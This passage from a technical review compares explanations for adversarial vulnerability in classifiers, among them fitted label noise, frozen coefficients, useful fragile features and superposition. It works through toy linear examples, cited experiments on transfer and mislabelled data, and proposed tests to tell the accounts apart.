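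f(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 × the average of cos(200πjx) for j = 1, …, 100.

At each training point, every cosine equals 1, so the prediction is exactly 1. At a distance of about 0.00007 on either side, the cosines together lower the prediction to about −0.1. Farther away, they mostly cancel and the prediction is close to 0.1.

The model is a good classifier, since its prediction has the correct sign for 99.3% of inputs, but it is poor at regression. Its squared error is 0.81, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. An attacker can make the model misclassify nearly every input by moving the input into the nearest dip, which is at most about 0.005 away. With more training points, the dips are even closer.

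The share s determines which tasks the model can do. Near s = 1, both regression and classification succeed. In this example, the dips cross zero only if s is below about 0.18. At s = 0.1, classification succeeds and regression fails. If s falls below roughly 1/100, the small ripples between training points also cross zero and classification begins to fail. These ranges agree with Narang and colleagues' finding that the vulnerability appears in an intermediate regime where classification succeeds and regression does not.

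The fitted coefficient vector is no longer than the true one, as always with a minimum-norm fit to correct labels. The prediction is steep because the features are steep. A cosine with 10,000 cycles in the interval goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.00005, so even a modest coefficient on it produces a large slope.

This result limits the shared explanation by showing that vulnerability does not require fitted noise when the features are nonlinear. It supports the broader idea that undetermined coefficients cause vulnerability, because the constant and the 100 fast waves cannot be told apart at the training points. As evidence that low test error and high sensitivity can coexist, the result is weaker than it first appears, because only the classification error is low. Measuring squared error on test data would reveal the problem. Narang and colleagues extend their analysis to features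 made from random sums of Fourier waves, where test error does follow a double descent curve.

### Clean labels and misdirected coefficients

A milder effect occurs even when the features are the raw inputs. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression on isotropic Gaussian inputs with correct labels. It allows only perturbations orthogonal to the true coefficient vector, which leave the true answer unchanged.

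In the earlier example with one training input, (1, 1), and true coefficients (1, 0), the minimum-norm fit is (½, ½). A ridge penalty gives (b, b) with b slightly below ½. The ordinary error is (1 − b)² + b², which is smallest at b = ½, so reducing b by h from there raises this error by only 2h². The response to the irrelevant coordinate falls by h, which is much larger than 2h² when h is small. Some positive penalty therefore always reduces the error under attack.

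Donhauser and colleagues derive the same trade-off for large n and p. They divide the coefficient error into a parallel part, along β∗, and an orthogonal part, at right angles to it. Ordinary error counts the two equally, but a label-preserving attack exploits only the orthogonal part. Let R be the ordinary error and Q the squared length of the orthogonal part. The average error under attack is

R + ε²Q + 2√(2/π) ε√(QR).

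For the minimum-norm fit, R = 1 − 1/γ and Q = (1/γ)(1 − 1/γ), where γ = p/n and ‖β∗‖ = 1. The table uses a budget of ε = 0.4, as in the paper's plots, and the ridge penalty that minimizes the error under attack.

| γ = p/n | Ordinary error, no penalty | Ordinary error, with penalty | Error under attack, no penalty | Error under attack, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
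| 5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

At γ = 5, the unpenalized fit does worse under attack than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1. Without an attack, however, the unpenalized fit has the lowest test error of any ridge solution, so a modeller who chose the penalty by ordinary test error would use no penalty.

These results limit the shared explanation, because the orthogonal error exists even without noise, random initialization or a peak at the threshold. It arises because the training data miss some directions, so the projection of β∗ onto the span of the data points in a different direction from β∗. This effect is small. On average, the orthogonal part is at most half as long as β∗, with the maximum at γ = 2, so it cannot produce the very large sensitivity that fitted noise can.

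The penalty's benefit also depends on restricting the attacker. If perturbations could point in any direction and the true answer changed with the input, the error under attack would again be a fixed multiple of the ordinary error, and without noise any penalty would increase both errors.

Donhauser and colleagues found a similar benefit in classification. They trained logistic regression on adversarially perturbed inputs, with 1,000 examples and eight times as many features. Both a ridge penalty and early stopping lowered the ordinary and the adversarial error. Early stopping also improved the robust accuracy of shallow neural networks on a cleaned set of MNIST 1s and 3s. In their regression setting, adversarial training with only label-preserving perturbations would not be a fair remedy, because constructing those perturbations requires knowing the direction of β∗, and with clean labels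 such training recovers the true coefficients.

### Separating consistent attacks from ordinary mistakes

A classifier can misclassify a perturbed input because it already misclassified the original, because the perturbation changed the true class, or because the perturbation changed only the classifier's prediction. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) separate these cases in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's decision without changing the score that determines the true label. If the true classifier is linear with weights w∗, such a perturbation must be orthogonal to w∗.

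Let ŵ be the fitted weights and ŵ⊥ the part of them at right angles to w∗. A consistent attack of Euclidean length ε exists on an input x exactly when

ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|.

For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, the probability of this is 2Φ(ε‖ŵ⊥‖/√(ŵᵀΣŵ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As in regression, the covariance weights the model's typical output but not its response to an attack. Vilucchio and colleagues accordingly find that a classifier is more vulnerable when its misalignment lies in low-variance directions.

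With isotropic inputs, a classifier can be accurate but not robust simply because the dimension is high. If the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w∗ is 0.99, the classifier mislabels 4.5% of inputs in any number of dimensions. But with perturbations 1% as long as a typical input, consistent attacks exist for 11% of inputs in 10,000 dimensions and 84% in a million. The small remaining error in the weights can come from limited data rather than label noise. Under the assumptions that Vilucchio and colleagues make, even the best possible estimator leaves some misalignment when the amount of data is finite.

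They measure this vulnerability in two ways. Consistent robust error counts every input that the model misclassifies before or after a consistent attack. Consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack and misclassifies after it. The difference is the ordinary error.

Vilucchio and colleagues use a model in which a few hidden variables determine the label and the classifier sees p noisy features derived from them. The attacker changes the hidden variables. For each p, the researchers choose the ridge penalty and the strength of adversarial training that give the best results. Over the range of p/n that they plot, consistent robust error falls as p grows, while consistent boundary error stays about level or rises slightly. The error without an attack must therefore be falling faster than boundary error rises.

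Both trends eventually reverse as p/n tends to infinity, with consistent robust error rising and consistent boundary error falling. The model's correlation with the true classifier tends to zero, so its ordinary error approaches 50%. Boundary error falls because the model classifies fewer inputs correctly, which leaves an attacker fewer correct answers to change. A lower boundary error therefore does not always mean a better model. Two-layer ReLU networks trained on the same kind of data showed the same qualitative trends.

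These findings refine the shared explanation by showing that, on the same data, adding features can make a model more robust by one measure but not by another. They also show that the location of a model's errors matters less if an attacker cannot reach them. Some combinations of the p features do not respond to the hidden variables at all, so large weights on them increase the model's random output but give this attacker nothing to exploit. In Hao and Zhang's setting, the attacker can change every feature directly, and can therefore exploit the weak directions that make overfitting harmless on average.

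## Other explanations: useful fragile features and superposition

In the unlearned-feature account, a model responds to a harmful perturbation because noise or random starting values set some of its coefficients. Two rival explanations hold that the model learned the response from its data. In one, the model relies on patterns that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to alter. In the other, a neural network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, and those features interfere with each other.

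Three kinds of evidence are relevant to choosing among these explanations: whether a perturbation built for one model also fools another (transfer), whether the perturbation depends on the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, and what a new model can learn from perturbed examples.

Whether a perturbation along an unlearned coordinate transfers between models depends on what set the coefficient. In the earlier two-point example, a label error of 0.1 produced a coefficient of 10 on an irrelevant coordinate. Any least-squares fit to those two points that starts from zero has the same coefficient, so the perturbation transfers. A second training set with a label error of −0.1 would give a coefficient of −10, and a step that raises the first model's prediction by 1 would lower the second's by 1. Coefficients frozen at their starting values change with the seed and not with the labels,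 so transfer depends on whether the models share a seed. In both cases, a new model could learn nothing about the true labels from the perturbation.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial vulnerability comes from real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function from the input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful change to each input that the budget allows. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including fragile ones that people can't see.

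Their mathematical example is a classification problem with two Gaussian classes. An input x with label y comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, and the most accurate classifier takes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent, each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose the first coordinate has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.02 and standard deviation 0.01. The classifier's weights are then 1 and 200. The second coordinate predicts the label better than the first (97.7% accuracy against 84.1%), and using both gives 98.7%. Moving the second coordinate by 0.04 towards the other class lowers this combined accuracy to 9%.

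The weights in this example are correct and contain no noise, so more data would not change them. Statistically, a perturbed input does look more like a typical member of the other class. The prediction counts as an error only because the attacker's change doesn't alter the label, which is why Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon.

They prove that, for a given total variance, this kind of vulnerability is lowest when the variance is the same in every direction. Training against an attacker replaces Σ with

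½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. The effect resembles a ridge penalty. With λ = 100, the weight of the second coordinate falls from 200 to 1.8, while that of the first barely changes. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 85%, but the same attack now lowers it only to 83%.

### Training on mislabelled perturbed images

To show that real image datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a target class, chosen either at random or by a fixed rule. They perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to the target class, and then replaced its label with the target. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. They trained new classifiers on it and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels:

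| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it pairs each image's visible content with a wrong label, so a classifier that learned from that content would do worse than guessing.

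In another experiment, they used an adversarially trained classifier to filter the data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in that classifier's last hidden layer. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a classifier with good accuracy both with and without attacks. When they filtered with a standard classifier instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

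The useful-pattern account also predicts that adversarial perturbations will transfer between models, because models trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the mislabelled dataset. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original classifier's perturbations.

This is strong evidence that ordinary perturbations contain real signal, but it doesn't show that the signal accounts for all of their effect on the model. Suppose the inputs to a linear classifier are isotropic, the true weights are w∗, and noise leaves the fitted weights ŵ pointing 45 degrees away from w∗. The fitted model is 75% accurate. Its adversarial perturbations point along ŵ, so half their squared length is signal and half is noise. If we perturb inputs toward random target labels and train a new linear model on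 a large number of these examples with those labels, its weights also point along ŵ. The new model is therefore 75% accurate on ordinary data, even though half of each perturbation was noise.

### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to remove the shared signal. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10 and ten more of the same design from different random starts. He looked for perturbations that made the target network choose a wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one, and tested them on a freshly trained network. He also repeated the mislabelling experiment, relabelling each image as the next class in order.

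| Attack budget | Perturbation | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Per pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Euclidean | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Euclidean | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The accuracy of 2.5% is below chance because the new network learned to match the images' visible content to the wrong labels. When the test labels were shifted in the same way, it scored 75.9%.

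The linear example behaves the same way. Removing the part of the perturbation along w∗ leaves only the fitted model's noise. The attack still works on the fitted model if it is about 41% longer, but it barely affects a model with independent noise. A new model trained on examples perturbed this way does no better than chance. A model that has learned real signal and also fitted noise can therefore produce both sets of results.

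In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never meant to claim that useful patterns cause all adversarial examples. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the trend they found, since these perturbations don't transfer to other models, and models trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images. The exchange shows that there are at least two kinds of perturbation. Standard attacks produce perturbations with a large component that is shared across models. Attackers can easily find the other kind, but only if they look for it.

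Nakkiran's networks all trained on the same images, so his method would also remove any fitted noise they shared. What remains depends on randomness in training. This fits the frozen-weights explanation but doesn't prove it, because networks with different starting weights can also learn different solutions.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which fitted noise is the only plausible cause of adversarial vulnerability. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after he trained a deep network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its predictions on nearly every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability required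 both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

Weakly sampled directions explain this result, and a linear model shows the same weakness. The images have 3,072 pixel values and vary little in any direction except from black to white. According to the formulas for label noise, an ordinary least-squares fit to 10,000 such images has coefficients whose absolute values add up to about 300, so a change of 0.01 per pixel can move the prediction by about 3. A typical prediction has a magnitude of about 0.8. The fit is still about 98% accurate on unperturbed images. With a million images, the same attack would move the prediction by only about 0.26.

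### How overlapping features interfere

The second rival explanation concerns the inside of a network. Many researchers think of a layer's activations as a sum of directions, one for each feature that the layer represents, such as "fur" or "wheels". If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the activations are h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. When the directions have length 1, reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

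A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles, so a network that represents more than m features must let some overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and Elhage and co-workers suggested in 2022 that it might cause adversarial examples. When features overlap, the measured value of one includes the sum of interference from the others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if each one contains only a few of the features, but an attacker can activate many at once.

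Suppose a layer with two neurons represents four classes. Class A points right, B points up, C points left and D points down. An input has evidence 1 for A and none for the others. An attacker lowers the evidence for A by ⅓ and raises the evidence for B and for C by ⅓ each. The correct answer is still A, with ⅔ against ⅓ each for B and C. But C points the opposite way from A, so the added evidence for C cancels another ⅓ of A. The network computes ⅓ for A and ⅓ for B, so a slightly larger change makes it choose B.

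If M feature directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps between any one direction and all M directions, including itself, add up to M/m. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by a Euclidean distance of ε can therefore change one readout by ε√(M/m), compared with ε when the directions don't overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the change is 2.2 times as large. Overlap in a single layer has a limited effect, unlike a small singular value, which can magnify label noise without limit. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect accumulates because an attacker can exploit interference again at each layer.

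### Evidence from toy models and image networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 of these networks, varying how rare the features were, since rarer features lead to more superposition. They then attacked each network with perturbations 10% as long as a typical input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, although it dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both, so vulnerability and superposition affected each other in these toy models.

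Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. Its reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained image classifiers (ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet), which they take as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of the learned directions in the last stage of the network. Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. Adversarial training might also make activations easier to reconstruct for another reason, such as by discarding information.

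Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with another measure. They computed an effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation was divided among its directions. If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this number. It as much as doubled on two-class image tasks, but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them.

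The two studies may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a reduction there would fit the pattern that Bereska and colleagues found for difficult tasks. A higher effective number of features also forces overlap only if that number exceeds the number of neurons. Still, Bereska and colleagues' results rule out the claim that networks always become robust by reducing superposition.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) used a classification task whose correct answer can be recomputed after every attack. The input contains evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network must pass the input through m neurons. When m equalled k, none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the correct class.

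Networks with a bottleneck of fixed size became more vulnerable as the number of classes grew. More classes could make a task easier to attack even without overlap, so the best comparison is between networks with similar numbers of classes. With five classes in five dimensions, 92% of examples survived the attack, compared with 31% for six classes in two dimensions. An independent replication in 2026, with longer training and stronger attacks, found 97% and 50%. Superposition can therefore cause vulnerability by itself, at least in this task.

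Stevinson and colleagues also report that attacks matched the best perturbation predicted from the feature directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and the attack follows gradients. The same close match appeared in the replication when m equalled k, where nothing overlapped and the attacks failed.

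They then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a bottleneck before the final layer. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Overlap in the final layer predicted these side effects much better when the bottleneck was tight. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without any bottleneck. These correlations describe how an attack affects the scores of other classes, but they don't show that overlap let smaller attacks succeed.

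### Transfer depends on what the data determine

Superposition's clearest prediction about transfer comes from the toy task. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different seeds and varied how often evidence for different classes appeared in the same input. When the classes were independent, many arrangements of the feature directions worked equally well, so each seed gave a different one and only 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the seeds gave nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

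Superposition therefore does not always predict transfer. If the data do not determine how the features are arranged, the arrangement depends on the random initialization, as a frozen coefficient does. The replication confirmed that transfer rises with correlation, although its exact rates differed. It also found that features that occur together can point in the same direction when the bottleneck is tight, whereas Stevinson and colleagues expected such features not to overlap.

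### An objection from the shape of networks

Under the superposition account, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of similar size and accuracy, because narrow layers force features to overlap. Huang and co-workers found the opposite in 2022, and critics have cited this as evidence against the account.

Defenders reply that superposition depends on the number of features per neuron, so two networks that learn the same features with the same number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. The critics respond that each layer has to pass on the information needed for the answer, so a narrow layer must pack it more densely.

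The disagreement is about whether every layer must represent every feature. Compare one layer of 400 neurons with four layers of 100, both representing 800 features. If the features are divided among the four layers, both networks have two features per neuron. If each layer must represent all 800, the narrow network has eight per neuron. Huang and co-workers' result counts against superposition only in the second case, and even then other effects of depth could outweigh the effect of superposition. Measuring feature overlap in each layer of such networks would provide better evidence than their shape does.

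### Superposition and double descent

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) connect superposition to double descent. They study a toy network that reconstructs its own input. Each input is a vector of 10,000 features, scaled to length 1. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999. In the main experiment, the network compresses the input into two neurons.

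With few training examples, the network memorizes them. The compressed examples form a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the features form no clear pattern. With many examples, five of the features form a pentagon, and the network barely represents the other 9,995. As the number of examples increases between these extremes, both arrangements break down, and test error rises before it falls.

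Two outside researchers repeated the experiment and found the same bump in test error, one of them with a tenth as many features. The other, Adam Jermyn, found a much higher peak and a transition at different dataset sizes. His networks switched to real features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, and changing the weight decay did not change when they switched.

The labels contain no errors, because the correct output is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues suggest that the unavoidable loss from compression acts as noise. Missing features have the same effect in linear regression. However, in linear regression the coefficient length and the test error peak together, whereas the network's weights were longest at about 30 examples, well before the bump in test error.

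Henighan and colleagues do not report measuring adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis measured it in a similar toy network but did not vary the number of training examples. So nobody has shown that vulnerability peaks at the bump. Attacking Henighan and colleagues' networks at each dataset size would test this directly.

### Where the explanations overlap

Random features can produce the same kind of interference. The model with one feature, x₁ + 0.7x₂, represents two input coordinates with a single number, so it also responds to the irrelevant second coordinate. This overlap comes from random weights, whereas in superposition the overlap is learned during training, usually in a way that does little harm on ordinary inputs. Adding random features also makes the unwanted responses cancel, while superposition occurs because the network has too few neurons for its features.

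Useful fragile patterns and fitted noise can lie along the same direction. In the Gaussian example, the second coordinate is weakly sampled because it varies very little, but it carries real signal. A least-squares fit to 100 examples would give it a coefficient of about 33, which noise would shift by roughly 2 up or down. Without any signal, noise alone would still produce a coefficient of about 7. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked such directions in real datasets, and their attack would work in both cases, so a large response to a weakly sampled direction is not enough to show that the model has fitted noise.

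Superposition may also explain the mislabelling experiment. In the four-class example, the perturbation towards B raises the real evidence for B and lowers the real evidence for A. Interference only makes the perturbation more effective than it should be. A new network trained on such examples with the label B could therefore learn something true about B. Gorton and Lewis make a similar argument but did not test it.

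In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove a theorem about a mechanism that fits none of these explanations neatly. They study two-layer ReLU networks on inputs that each combine a few features from a long list. The features are orthogonal and there are no more of them than input dimensions, so they don't need to overlap. Even with unlimited data, gradient descent adds what they call a dense mixture to each neuron, which is a small amount of many features. An ordinary input contains few of those features and hardly activates the mixture, but a small change to the input in the mixture's direction activates all of them at once.

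The mixture comes from the data and gradient descent, not from the random initialization, so the perturbations transfer between models trained with different seeds. Transfer therefore does not prove that a perturbation uses a pattern a good classifier needs. Adversarial training can remove the mixture while leaving most of each neuron's weights unchanged.

### Observations that would separate them

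Most transfer experiments change the random seed but keep the training data. Changing the two separately would be more informative:

| Source of the sensitivity | Same data, new seed | New data, same seed | New data, new seed | Can a new model learn true labels from the perturbations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted label noise | Transfers | Does not transfer | Does not transfer | No |
| Frozen starting values | Does not transfer | Transfers | Does not transfer | No |
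| Useful fragile patterns | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers | Yes |
| Superposition, arrangement fixed by the data | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers | Probably, in part |
| Superposition, arrangement left open | Rarely transfers | Unclear | Rarely transfers | Probably, in part |

The first two rows apply most exactly to linear models. In a random-features model, noise affects the prediction through features that depend on the seed, so fitted noise would transfer less well to a model with a new seed. For the second row to hold, the starting values must also lie in directions absent from both datasets.

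Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier findings that standard perturbations transfer between models trained on separate samples of data. Neither fitted noise nor frozen weights would explain this, so unlearned coefficients cannot be the main reason that standard attacks on image classifiers transfer. Unlearned coefficients remain a good explanation for perturbations like Nakkiran's, which affect only one network.

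Another test is to collect more data. With 100 times as many examples, the fitted noise in a coefficient shrinks by a factor of about 10, but the coefficient of a useful fragile pattern barely changes. Frozen weights also stay the same unless the new examples vary in directions that the old ones did not.

Explanations based on useful patterns and on a fixed superposition arrangement predict the same transfer, so separating them requires changing the network instead of the data. Widening a bottleneck lets features stop overlapping without changing the patterns in the data. If the smallest successful perturbation then grows while accuracy stays the same, overlap was part of the cause. Stevinson and colleagues' toy task comes close to this test. For image classifiers, the experiment would also have to hold training time and effective regularization constant, since either can change robustness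 on its own.
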